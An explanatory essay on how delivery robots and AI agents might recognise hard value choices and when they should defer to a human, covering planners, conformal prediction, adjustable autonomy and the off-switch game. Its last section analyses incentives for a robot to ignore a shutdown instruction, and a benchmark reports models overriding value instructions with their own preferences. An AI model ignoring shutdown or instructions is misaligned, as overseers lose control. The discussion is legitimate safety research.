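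Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI cannot resolve hard choices, even in principle, and should not try. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to a single number. Given any two numbers, either one is bigger or they are equal. But when two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good, so a single objective function has to misrepresent them, however much data or intelligence the machine has.

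I accept the part about numbers, except that a system with several sets of weights, like the rows of the earlier table, can leave two options unranked. But the argument proves less than it seems to.

If a choice really is hard, there is no better option for a human or a machine to find. Goodman therefore also needs Chang's theory of commitment to conclude that a person has to choose.

Goodman's main example is also hard to reconcile with Laitinen and Sahlgren's argument. An employer wants an algorithm that recommends job candidates fairly with regard to sex. Researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness, and some of the most natural ones conflict mathematically, so a system that satisfies one will nearly always violate another. Goodman thinks these definitions are on a par, and that only people can commit to one, which engineers can then build into the system. But the employer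 makes this commitment in advance, and the algorithm may then assess thousands of applicants without anyone consulting the employer about each one. If that is a proper use of human agency, a policy about bus queues set in advance could be one too.

Goodman does warn against drifting, but the warning is about high-stakes choices, not a 20-minute detour. Goodman's examples are the narrator of Camus's *The Stranger*, who drifts into murder, and Hannah Arendt's remarks on people who went along with the Nazis without conviction.

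Wang has two doubts about having a machine stop and ask a human. One is that Chang never explains why machines must recognize hard choices, even though people have long let ordinary software choose for them without requiring this. The other is that a self-driving car might meet many hard choices on a single trip, and handing them all to a person would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. Wang thinks it makes more sense to worry about hard choices where decisions are infrequent or slow, which could include those of a delivery robot that has already stopped.

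### Settings, public rules and predictions

The best-known proposal for deciding in advance is *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017), which describes a control that lets passengers choose the moral approach their car will follow when it can't avoid an accident. The manufacturer only has to make the choice possible and ensure that the car follows it.

The philosopher Jason Millar argues for leaving such choices to users. He calls a technology a moral proxy when it answers a moral question on someone's behalf, and compares designers who choose the answer to doctors who make an end-of-life decision without asking the patient. The comparison is strongest when the user alone bears the consequences. A patient who refuses a ventilator gives up their own treatment, but a passenger who turns the knob also changes the risk to people outside the car.

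Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would leave everyone worse off, including the people who choose them. Their argument is about cars, but it carries over to pavements. Suppose two neighbors both order deliveries and both walk to the shops. A robot that pushes through queues is worth 2 points to its customer and costs the other neighbor 3. These numbers are invented, and the table gives the result for you:

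| Your setting | Neighbor's robot gives way | Neighbor's robot pushes through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give way | 0 | −3 |
| Push through | +2 | −1 |

You gain 2 points by choosing "push through", whatever your neighbor does. Your neighbor is in the same position, so you both choose it and end up at −1, when you could both have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Gogoll and Müller propose solving it with a mandatory setting for everyone.

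The objection assumes that people choose selfishly, and some won't. But it applies to phone calls as much as to settings. If every customer who gets a call says "go through", the pavement will be full of robots pushing past people. Asking the user each time doesn't avoid the dilemma and may hide it, because nobody sees the policy that the answers add up to.

A public rule does avoid this problem. A city council could require delivery robots to go around any queue that would have to move. The council wouldn't need to make the customer's commitment, though Laitinen and Sahlgren might object that without it the rule is only a policy. A speed limit removes some of a driver's options without expressing the driver's personal values, and a hard choice can arise only between the options that remain. A council also has authority over everyone who uses the pavement, which neither the maker nor the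 customer has. But it doesn't know the circumstances of each delivery, so the same rule would send a robot carrying an adrenaline injector the long way around unless the council had thought to make an exception.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings, on deontological grounds (duties and rights) and utilitarian ones (overall welfare), and defends having none at all. This may be tenable for crashes, which are rare. It is harder to defend in the scaffolding case, because a planner that trades delay against crowding already has a setting of some kind, even if no one calls it ethical.

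The robot could also predict what the customer would say from their past orders and answers, and a good prediction would save a call. But Villiger explains that a record of choices wouldn't distinguish commitment from preference, or drifting from indifference. If tennis and soccer are on a par for you and you commit to tennis, you will choose tennis again, as if you had always preferred it. If you merely drift into tennis, you may play soccer next week, as if you didn't mind which. Chang's objection, in Cheng's summary, is that even an accurate prediction of how someone would commit doesn't replace the commitment. That seems right, and it also applies to permission. A neighbor who takes your ladder because he correctly guesses you would lend it still doesn't have your consent. For small things, though, people often tolerate a good guess if they can correct it afterwards.

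### Tossing a coin

Laitinen and Sahlgren end their paper by suggesting that perhaps a robot should treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and "flip a coin", which could make calling a human unnecessary. They don't endorse this, but they think it is worth a closer look. The robot would still have to identify which choices are hard, or it might choose at random between jostling people in a queue and letting a customer die.

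Chang argues that tossing a coin in a hard choice is never "intrinsically" permissible, meaning that how the options relate to one another never justifies it. Extrinsic grounds, such as what would save the most time, still might. A robot choosing between the queue and the detour has such a ground if it is blocking half a narrow pavement while it waits for someone to answer the phone.

Wang goes further and thinks arbitrary picking is entirely appropriate in some hard choices, such as whether to vacation in Lisbon, which is cheaper, or in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Chang would think it at least partly wrong to settle this by tossing a coin. They agree about graver cases like that of Sartre's student. The scaffolding case is surely closer to the vacation choice, and if Wang is right about that choice, there is nothing wrong with the robot tossing a coin.

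Randomizing takes little time and few resources, and Wang adds that it may be fairer. If the robot tossed a coin, over many deliveries the queue would have to move about half the time and the customer would have to wait the other half, whereas a fixed rule would always put the burden on the same side. The robot should toss only once per conflict, because tossing again each time it replans could leave the customer with the longer of two detours.

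Wang's doubt is that a random pick weakens accountability, because it cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions and so partly releases the agent from answering for the result. This is less worrying for a delivery robot than for a person, because the company that chose to have the robot pick at random can still answer for that policy. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even counts some loss of responsibility as an advantage of autonomous machines, which can make certain painful choices for people. Few customers would find choosing a route painful, but many would be glad not to be asked.

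### Whether an operator can answer for the customer

The remote human who answers a robot's request is likely to be an employee. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue against leaving hard choices to designers because designers decide too early and are the wrong people to decide. A remote operator decides at the right time and can see the queue on a screen. But the operator works for the same company as the designer, and being on shift doesn't give anyone the right to accept a delay on someone else's behalf.

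Remote operators need the authority to settle a hard choice only when they have to choose between values, and much of their work doesn't involve that. For example, a Waymo car asked a remote agent in Michigan whether a school bus's signals were on, which anyone with a clear view could have answered.

The customer's permission could give an operator this authority. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics institute, points out in a discussion of AI agents that consent has a subject, a scope and a duration. If you lend someone your car for an errand, you haven't authorized every journey. A customer might agree, when ordering, that staff may choose the route for this delivery as long as it arrives no more than 30 minutes late. The operator then knows what the permission covers, how far it goes and when it ends. A sentence deep in the terms of service that lets the company "make any decision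 in connection with the service" specifies none of these, and it would be hard to argue that a customer who accepted it had handed over the choice.

Often the operator won't need the customer's permission, because the choice belongs to the company. If the customer paid for delivery between seven and nine, and both routes arrive by eight, the customer has no special claim over which one the robot takes. The operator acts with the company's authority, provided the company lets employees in that job make such decisions. The customer gets a say when a detour would make the company break its promise to deliver on time, or when the customer has told the company something that changes what the promise means, such as that they are in pain.

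Neither the customer nor the company can give permission to break traffic law. If a car would have to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down van, a passenger cannot authorize the crossing, and a remote operator can do so only if the law gives operators that authority, as it does for police officers directing traffic.

An operator can't commit for the customer in Chang's sense, just as no one can fall in love on another person's behalf. The operator can follow the customer's known wishes, as a relative does for a patient who can't speak, or can commit on the company's behalf, if the company has decided to be one whose robots don't make people move. The operator needs to know which of these two jobs the call requires.

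The passenger with the suitcases, whose taxi can't find a space, is easier to consult because she is in the car. She can agree to walk the 150 meters in the rain, since she is the one who would have to do it with her suitcases. She has much less say over whether a dozen drivers should wait behind her. If she says she would rather walk, the taxi can drive on to the free space without calling anyone.

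## How a robot could recognise a choice it should not make alone

A robot can call someone about a hard choice only if its software can tell hard choices from easy ones, and ordinary planning software can't. Wang calls this the identification problem and argues that it affects every current AI agent designed to find the best option.

### Why a planner always finds a winner

A motion planner compares possible paths and picks one. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, describe the weighted sum as the most common way to combine several objectives into one. If a path has costs c₁, c₂ and so on, such as travel time and closeness to obstacles, its total is

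C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

where each w is the weight on one cost. The planner takes the path with the lowest total. If the numbers are merits instead of costs, it takes the highest.

Suppose the medicine robot scores its routes from 0 to 10 for promptness and for pedestrians' ease. Going through the queue gets 9 and 4, and the detour gets 5 and 8. If promptness has weight w and ease has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

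- going through: 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w
- detour: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

The two totals are equal when w is 0.5. If the engineers happened to choose 0.51, going through would score 6.55 and the detour 6.47, so the robot would drive into the queue without reporting any difficulty, just as it would if the totals were 9 and 2.

This planner can only find a winner or an exact tie, and a tie fails the small-improvement test. At a weight of 0.5, both routes score 6.5. If the detour becomes slightly faster, raising its promptness score to 5.5, its total rises to 6.75 and it wins.

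*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) notes that engineers often treat a weight like 0.51 as just a tuning parameter. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that when values conflict, "there is no right weighting to know". That may be true in the scaffolding case, but many weightings would still be wrong.

A weighted sum can also rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose the robot could wait a few minutes for the bus to take some of the people away. Waiting scores 6.5 for promptness and 6 for ease, so its total is 6 + 0.5w. The detour beats this at any weight up to 0.5, and going through beats it at any weight from 0.5 up. Many people would choose to wait, but no weights will make the planner do so. Razzaq and colleagues point out this general limitation. They discuss scoring each path by its largest weighted cost instead. This method can in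 principle reach such compromises, but engineers can't easily predict which trade-off a given set of weights will produce, and it still reduces each path to a single number.

### Pareto fronts and entropy

A planner doesn't need weights if it keeps every Pareto optimal path, meaning every path that the robot can't improve on in one respect without doing worse in another. The trade-offs these paths offer make up the Pareto front. Going through, taking the detour and waiting for the bus are all on the front.

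Many options that nobody should choose are also Pareto optimal. If the robot is carrying an adrenaline injector, the detour might score 0 for promptness, but it still scores 8 for ease and so stays on the Pareto front. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are Pareto optimal because each is better than the other on at least one criterion.

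The front doesn't separate hard choices from ties either. A shopper might be exactly indifferent between a bag of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bag of 1 apple and 7 oranges, or might find the choice hard. Both bags are Pareto optimal in either case.

Pareto fronts are useful for eliminating bad options. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States, identified those that were outright worse than another, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers, who can spend months on such a decision. A delivery robot that asked a remote human whenever two routes were on the Pareto front would ask on almost every street, because the faster route often disturbs somebody a little more.

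Another possible sign of a hard choice is high entropy in the software's output. Many learned systems give each possible action a probability, and entropy measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. With two actions, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, while a 10–90 split has about 0.47 bits. Wang objects that an even split can also come from uncertainty or from equally good options. For example, it may be unclear whether a gap is wide enough for the robot, or there may be the same room on both sides of a lamp post. Entropy can also be low when a choice is hard. A robot trained on examples in which other robots always drove through queues may give driving through a probability of 99 percent.

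Large language models can explain quite well why a choice is hard. Wang accepts this but regards these explanations as predictions of what people would say. With enough human judgments to learn from, a model could in theory label hard choices accurately. Wang doubts that anyone could collect those judgments, since people's choices rarely show whether they were torn, indifferent or unsure, and most people don't draw these distinctions. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that parity can't be worked out from a separate score for each option, so the training data would have to record it for each pair of options.

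This seems too pessimistic about delivery routes. A company could describe the scaffolding case in full, ask people whether going through is better or worse than a 20-minute detour, and then ask the same about an 18-minute detour. Someone who answers "neither" both times, but prefers the shorter detour to the longer one, has taken the small-improvement test without needing to know any philosophical terms.

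### Running several planners at once

Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of planners with slightly different weights. Each planner represents one of the reasonable rankings in Hájek and Rabinowicz's model. If they all rank the same option highest, the robot takes it. If they all score the options as equal, it can take either. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard and the robot can ask someone. Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it.

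Suppose any weight on promptness from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, and the robot runs five planners. The "slightly faster" detour below scores 5.5 for promptness, and the "much faster" one scores 8. Both score 8 for ease, like the original detour.

| Weight on promptness | Going through | Original detour | Slightly faster detour | Much faster detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 6.00 | 6.80 | 7.00 | 8.00 |
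| 0.45 | 6.25 | 6.65 | 6.88 | 8.00 |
| 0.50 | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.75 | 8.00 |
| 0.55 | 6.75 | 6.35 | 6.63 | 8.00 |
| 0.60 | 7.00 | 6.20 | 6.50 | 8.00 |

The planners choose different actions for the original detour, so the robot asks. The slightly faster detour moves the crossing point from 0.5 to about 0.53, which is still inside the range, so the robot asks again. The much faster detour scores higher than going through at every permissible weight, so the robot takes it without asking. The ensemble also handles the adrenaline injector correctly. A detour with 0 for promptness scores at most 4.8, while going through scores at least 6, so all the planners choose to go through.

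A single planner that calls whenever two totals are close, say within 0.3 of each other, would sometimes call when the values don't conflict. Suppose the gap is closed and the robot has to choose between two detours that score 5 and 5.2 for promptness and 8 each for ease. At a weight of 0.5, their totals differ by only 0.1, so the robot would call, even though the second detour is faster and just as easy on pedestrians. The five planners would all pick the second detour.

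The ensemble may also remind engineers of robust optimization, which picks the option with the best worst case. Across this range of weights, the worst total is 6.00 for going through and 6.20 for the original detour, so a robust planner would take the detour without calling anyone. Wang explains that robust optimization assumes one set of weights is correct but unknown. The ensemble assumes that several sets are acceptable and that no further fact would single one out.

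Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and use more computing than a single planner. Scoring two known routes with five sets of weights takes hardly any extra computing, but searching for new routes with each set takes more. An ensemble of weighted sums also misses any option that all its planners miss, so it will never suggest waiting for the bus. When the robot calls a person, it should also offer other routes from the Pareto front, so that they don't have to choose between two options when there is a third.

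### Who sets the permissible range

Someone still has to decide that 0.4 to 0.6 is the right range. If the engineers decide, they also determine which choices count as hard and therefore when anyone else gets a say.

*Ethics2vec* (2025) suggests a way to learn about a user's weights from the decisions the user endorses. Suppose going through a queue scores 9 for promptness and 4 for ease, while a long detour scores 3 and 8, and the customer approves when the robot goes through. If the customer's values work like a weighted sum, promptness must have a weight of at least 0.4. Later the customer approves of a detour down an empty street, which scores 5 and 10, when going through would again have scored 9 and 4. The weight must then be at most 0.6. Together, the two approvals give the range in the table, 0.4 to 0.6.

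But that range may only reflect how little the company knows about the customer, who might have a weight of 0.47 that a few more answers would reveal. A range of permissible weights wouldn't narrow to a single value as more answers came in. The customer's approval is also very weak evidence of what the people in the queue would consider reasonable, so a range based on customers alone would probably favour promptness. A city council could limit this by capping the weight on promptness and letting customers choose any weight below the cap.

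Surveys of the public would help, but only if they let people say that neither option is better. Researchers often ask people to pick one of two options and then fit a model to their answers. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forcing people to choose at best hides the conflict within them, and at worst leads them to answer arbitrarily, so that the model misrepresents them.

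*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) treats people who change their answer when the options are reordered as nearly indifferent between the two values. For the most conflicted pair of values, 26.7 percent of people changed their answer. Among those who answered consistently, majorities ranged from 52 to 74 percent. When leading AI models agreed with the human majority, they gave its answer in 87 to 99 percent of trials. A company that used an AI model to stand in for the public would therefore risk setting far too narrow a range.

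### Asking when unsure

Researchers have worked much more on getting machines to ask for help when they are uncertain. In **learning to defer**, a system learns when to rely on its own prediction and when to pass a case to an expert. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this work to papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) sets out the costs for predicting a number. Let Y be the true outcome, h the machine's prediction, M the expert's answer and β the fee for consulting the expert:

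- acting alone costs (Y − h)²
- asking costs (Y − M)² + β

For example, the robot might need to estimate how many minutes the queue will take to clear. If its estimate is typically off by 3 minutes and a remote operator's by 1, the squared error is 9 if the robot acts alone and 1 if it asks. Asking also adds a penalty β, so the robot should ask if β is less than 8.

This works because the queue clears at a particular time, so we can check afterward whose estimate was closer. If choosing between going through and taking the detour is a hard choice, there is no true outcome Y to compare with the robot's decision or the operator's. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) improves on earlier methods by allowing for experts who become less reliable, for instance from tiredness. Its system tracks how the expert's recent answers turned out, but an operator who has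 spent the morning settling hard choices has no record of right and wrong answers.

A company could define Y as what the customer would have said, but once the system could predict customers' answers well, it would stop calling them and act without their permission.

**Conformal prediction** turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options that probably contains the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to build KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The system works as follows:

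1. People label the right next step in a few hundred example situations. For each one, the system subtracts the language model's confidence in the right step from 1, so a high number means that the model did badly.
2. The system sorts these numbers and chooses a cutoff. With 400 examples and a target of 85 percent, the basic formula picks the 341st smallest.
3. In a new situation, the language model suggests four possible steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score.
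4. The system keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 minus the cutoff. If only one is left, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks a person.

If the cutoff were 0.8, the robot would keep options with a confidence of at least 0.2. If its confidence were 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.3 for the metal one, it would keep both and ask which to use.

The method guarantees that the set will contain the right step in at least 85 percent of new situations, provided they resemble the labeled examples. This holds even if the language model's confidence is badly off, because a worse model produces larger sets and more questions. To extend the guarantee to completing the task, Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the step.

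In a kitchen test, a robot using KnowNo chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time and asked for help in 67 percent of cases. Without help, it chose correctly 62 percent of the time. A simpler method needed help in 81 percent of cases to match KnowNo's success rate. Even so, a delivery company could hardly staff a service in which two-thirds of decisions needed a call to a human.

More recent systems extend the idea. *INSIGHT* (2025) generates help requests for models that turn images and instructions into movements, and *CPNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction to choose navigation actions for a robot searching for an object. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) distinguish between a robot that doesn't know what the user wants and one that can't do it. If someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the robot may need to ask whether that person is left-handed.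 If none of its planned movements would get the block into the hole, it asks a person to guide its arm.

These methods are limited in value conflicts because they need someone to label the correct options beforehand. If the labelers always mark going through a queue as correct, a well-calibrated robot will confidently go through and still meet the guarantee.

Labelers might mark both routes as acceptable. KnowNo has a version for such cases, such as bringing someone a soda when either Coke or Sprite will do, but it only requires the set to contain at least one acceptable option. The robot could keep "go through", drop the detour and proceed without asking. Yuan and colleagues calibrate their system to include every option labeled correct, so their robot would be more likely to ask at the scaffolding, but also more likely to ask which side of a lamp post to pass on, where both sides are also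 acceptable. Their labels come from the user, so the robot would learn what the customer wants but not what is reasonable to ask of the people in the queue.

Still, a robot could use conformal prediction together with an ensemble. Wang's planners all work from the same scores, so if the camera has missed a pushchair, they may agree on the wrong route. The robot should first check whether it is sure enough of the facts, and only then compare the permissible weights.

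### How robot models handle value conflicts

A 2026 benchmark tests how AI models for household robots choose when human values conflict. It contains 8,707 scenes, each with a realistic generated image of a home, a description of what the robot is doing, and several actions that put different values first. The researchers created the scenes by giving language models details about real respondents to the World Values Survey and asking for everyday situations in which reasonable people could disagree. They started with 16,000 scenarios and discarded nearly half, mostly because the scenario or the image failed a quality check.

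The researchers tested ten models that process images and text. When the models could choose freely, they tended to favor safety and accommodating people's behavior, and they chose privacy-protecting actions less often than one would expect.

The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models chose a suitable action 65 to 80 percent of the time when they already favored that value, but only 13 to 25 percent of the time when they did not. Random guessing would have scored about 20 percent. Misunderstanding explains only part of the low scores, because even when the models correctly identified which value an action served, they followed instructions that conflicted with their preference only 16 to 29 percent of the time. Further training helped a lot, raising one small model's score from 18 to 78 percent.

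The researchers tested openly available models, many of them small, and left out the leading commercial ones, so the results may not apply to the best systems of late 2026. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model recognises a hard choice. Every question requires an action, so a model could get a perfect score without ever asking for help.

But the results matter for a robot that asks a human. If the customer replies "put the pedestrians first" and the robot's model is strongly biased toward punctuality, the robot may go through the queue anyway. It would be safer to ask the customer to choose a route and have ordinary software carry out that choice.

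### False alarms and missed conflicts

A robot can raise a false alarm by asking a human to decide when one option is plainly better, or it can miss a value conflict and make a hard choice alone.

The width of the permissible range affects how often the robot raises false alarms and how often it misses hard choices. Suppose it meets many queues where going through scores 9 for promptness and 4 for ease, while the detour always scores 8 for ease and its promptness is spread evenly from 0 to 10. With weights of 0.4–0.6, the planners disagree in 33 percent of cases. They disagree in 73 percent if the company widens the range to 0.3–0.7, and in 16 percent if it narrows the range to 0.45–0.55. So if 0.4–0.6 was right, with the wide range more than half of the robot's calls are false alarms, and with the narrow range it misses about half of the hard choices.

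Each false alarm leaves the robot waiting on the pavement and takes up a person's time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when experts have limited capacity, how much is lost by asking them depends on how busy they already are. A needless call about shampoo could delay the answer to a robot blocking a wheelchair user.

Disagreement between models can produce many such calls. Yuan and colleagues compared their system with one that asked for a person's help whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. In a task that involved putting a cup in a bin, people had to intervene for 16 percent of the robot's steps under that system and 6 percent under theirs. The copies often disagreed about details that didn't matter, such as how to grip the cup. Wang's planners would disagree about values instead, but they could still raise needless alarms if their weights varied too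 much.

A robot that misses one conflict does little harm, because neither route was better, but the customer loses the chance to decide or give permission. The harm grows when a whole fleet uses a weight of 0.51, because pedestrians will have to move at every queue like the one at the scaffolding.

A company can address this without having its robots call more often. The robots could run the ensemble in the background and record each disagreement, while still following an existing rule or choosing at random. If the records show that robots meet the same bus queue every weekday morning, the company can settle that conflict once with the people who have authority over it, instead of calling a customer each time.

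## When asking is worth the wait

The medicine robot reaches the scaffolding and can't tell whether the gap is wide enough. It can act on its own estimate or ask a remote operator to look through its cameras. The operator is more likely to be right, but people will have to squeeze past the robot while it waits for an answer, and sometimes no answer will come.

Asking is worth the wait when its expected loss is lower than that of acting alone. Let e_r be the robot's chance of choosing wrongly, e_h the human's chance, and L the loss from a wrong choice. Each second of waiting adds a loss c, and the average wait is t seconds. With probability q nobody answers, which adds a further loss F and leaves the robot to choose for itself.

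- acting alone costs e_r L
- asking costs ct + (1 − q)e_h L + q(F + e_r L)

Asking is cheaper when

(1 − q)(e_r − e_h)L > ct + qF

The left side is the benefit of the human's better judgment, reduced by the chance that the human doesn't answer, and the right side is the loss from making the call.

This calculation uses invented numbers. The robot misjudges 20 gaps in 100 and the operator misjudges 5. A wrong choice carries a penalty of 100 points, because the robot gets wedged between the poles or makes a needless detour. The penalty for blocking the pavement is 0.2 points per second, so a wrong choice is as bad as blocking it for 500 seconds. One call in 50 goes unanswered, and each unanswered call carries a penalty of 50 points.

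| | 30-second wait | 90-second wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of asking: 0.98 × 0.15 × 100 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Cost of waiting | 6 | 18 |
| Expected cost of no answer | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost of asking | 7 | 19 |
| Best decision | Ask | Don't ask |

The break-even point is a wait of 68.5 seconds.

A robot with better judgment should call less often. If new sensors halve its error rate to 10 percent, the benefit of asking falls to 4.9, and even the 30-second call isn't worth making. Higher stakes make asking more worthwhile. If a wrong choice loses 1,000 points, the benefit is 147, which easily justifies a 90-second wait. With the original numbers and a 30-second wait, the robot should stop asking once more than about 14 percent of its calls go unanswered. The wait also grows when many robots call at once.

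A company can estimate both error rates by sending operators a sample of cases that its robots have already decided, then comparing both sets of answers with what happened. The company shouldn't rely on the robot's own confidence. A robot that is wrong 20 percent of the time but estimates its error rate at 8 percent would calculate a benefit of 2.9 and never call an operator.

### When to stop waiting

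Once the robot has called a human, it has to keep deciding whether to wait. Researchers in adjustable autonomy study systems that adjust how much they decide for themselves as circumstances change. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes what happened when a California research group gave its members software assistants in 2000. Each assistant, named Friday, could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch.

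The first version learned from examples when to hand a decision to its user, and then waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat in a meeting room while an assistant waited to hear whether its user was coming. The researchers added a five-minute time-out, after which the assistant decided for itself, but this caused other problems. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule didn't include the nuisance to everyone else.

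Scerri and colleagues replaced this with what they call transfer-of-control strategies, which are plans for passing a decision back and forth. They write H for giving the decision to the human and A for letting the software agent decide. H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone". A third symbol, D, stands for buying time, for example by telling everyone that the meeting will start 15 minutes late. For a simple request to one person, the expected value of a strategy is

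∫ P(t)[Q(t) − W(t)] dt

where P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q(t) is the quality of the decision and W(t) is the cost of the delay so far. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a value of 14.8 to the agent deciding alone, −277 to asking and waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 to asking and then taking the decision back. Adding a delay to buy time raised the value only slightly, to 42.05.

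According to one of their results, a robot should take a decision back from the human when the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. In the scaffolding example, that difference is (e_r − e_h)L, or 15 points. Suppose a reply is equally likely to arrive in any second and takes 30 seconds on average. Each further second of waiting then has a 1/30 chance of bringing a reply, so it is worth half a point. If a second of waiting costs 0.2 points, the robot should keep waiting, however long it has already waited. If a bus pulls in and its passengers crowd onto the pavement, raising the cost to 0.6 points a second, the robot should decide at once.

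In practice, a robot should rarely wait indefinitely, because the longer the customer is silent, the less likely they are to reply soon. After three minutes without a reply, the customer has probably left the phone in another room. The chance of a reply in the next second is then much lower than 1/30, so a time-out makes sense.

The medicine robot can gain time by backing out of the gap to where the pavement is wider. Scerri and colleagues found that gaining time helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low, since extra time makes little difference if the customer is about to answer or has gone out. They also tested randomly generated groups of possible decision-makers, and in 70 percent of cases the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. When delay did very little harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best judge and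 leave it with them. When delay did a lot of harm, it was usually to give that judge a brief chance to answer and then take the decision back.

The new assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months without repeating the earlier serious failures. This is encouraging, but the users were about ten colleagues, some of whom had built the system, and no one was stuck outside in bad weather while an assistant waited for an answer.

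Humans can also start a transfer of control. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, compared robots that only the remote operator could switch between manual and autonomous driving with robots whose software could switch as well. Letting the software switch improved navigation and reduced the operator's workload in a simulation, but on a real robot the operator and the software sometimes conflicted over control. A delivery company would face a mild version of this problem if a customer's "go around" arrived just after the robot had timed out and set off through the queue. The company needs a rule for late answers, such as accepting them until the robot enters the gap.

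### The off-switch game

In a well-known AI safety paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that under certain assumptions, a robot that is unsure what a human wants never does worse by letting the human decide. They were studying when a machine has an incentive to leave its off switch alone, but the reasoning applies to any proposal that a human can veto, so it seems to make this arithmetic unnecessary.

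In the game, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The human knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. Switching off is worth 0. A rational human approves the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as the robot's best choice without asking, max(average of U, 0).

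*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a software assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, which is worth 30 on average, and a 40 percent chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

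The game sets the asking rule's e_h, c and q to zero. The human's answer is always right, asking carries no penalty, and the answer always arrives, so the robot has no reason not to ask. The theorem is correct, but designers of real robots need to know what happens when these assumptions fail.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves relaxed the first assumption. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over its best unaided choice is

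Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to approve as the action gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Asking is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the human's answers follow her real interests. In the toddler's case, it is clear what the car should do, and the answers would be close to random.

Neth shows that even a small error rate can make asking worse than acting. Suppose Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice will like the hotel, because its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should not ask if ε is above about 1.2 percent. Alice could easily mislead him more often than that by mishearing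 the question or saying yes to be polite.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, the answer could never lower Rob's expected value. That guarantee doesn't apply to deferring, because Rob then has to do what Alice says. A delivery robot that weighs its customer's reply as one more piece of evidence is still making the decision itself.

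*The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that asking has no downside. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a household robot that asks whether to shut down before every small action, such as picking up a mug, which makes it safe but practically useless. If asking has a downside, the best robot sometimes acts on an uncertain guess instead. The post also shows that a yes-or-no reply can be too limited. If a robot has 100 turns and the human rejects its first proposal by telling it to shut down, the robot may do better to ignore the instruction and propose something else. Letting the human reply "wait" removes this incentive. A customer choosing a route should have a similar option, such as "neither, stay where you are".

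The human in the original game also knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her operating system is old or new, the assistant knows whether the code is old or new, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running old code gains 3 points on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. Running new code gains 5 points on the new system but crashes the old one, losing 5.

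If the assistant always asks, the human does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant knows that old code can't do much harm, but the human can't see which code she is approving.

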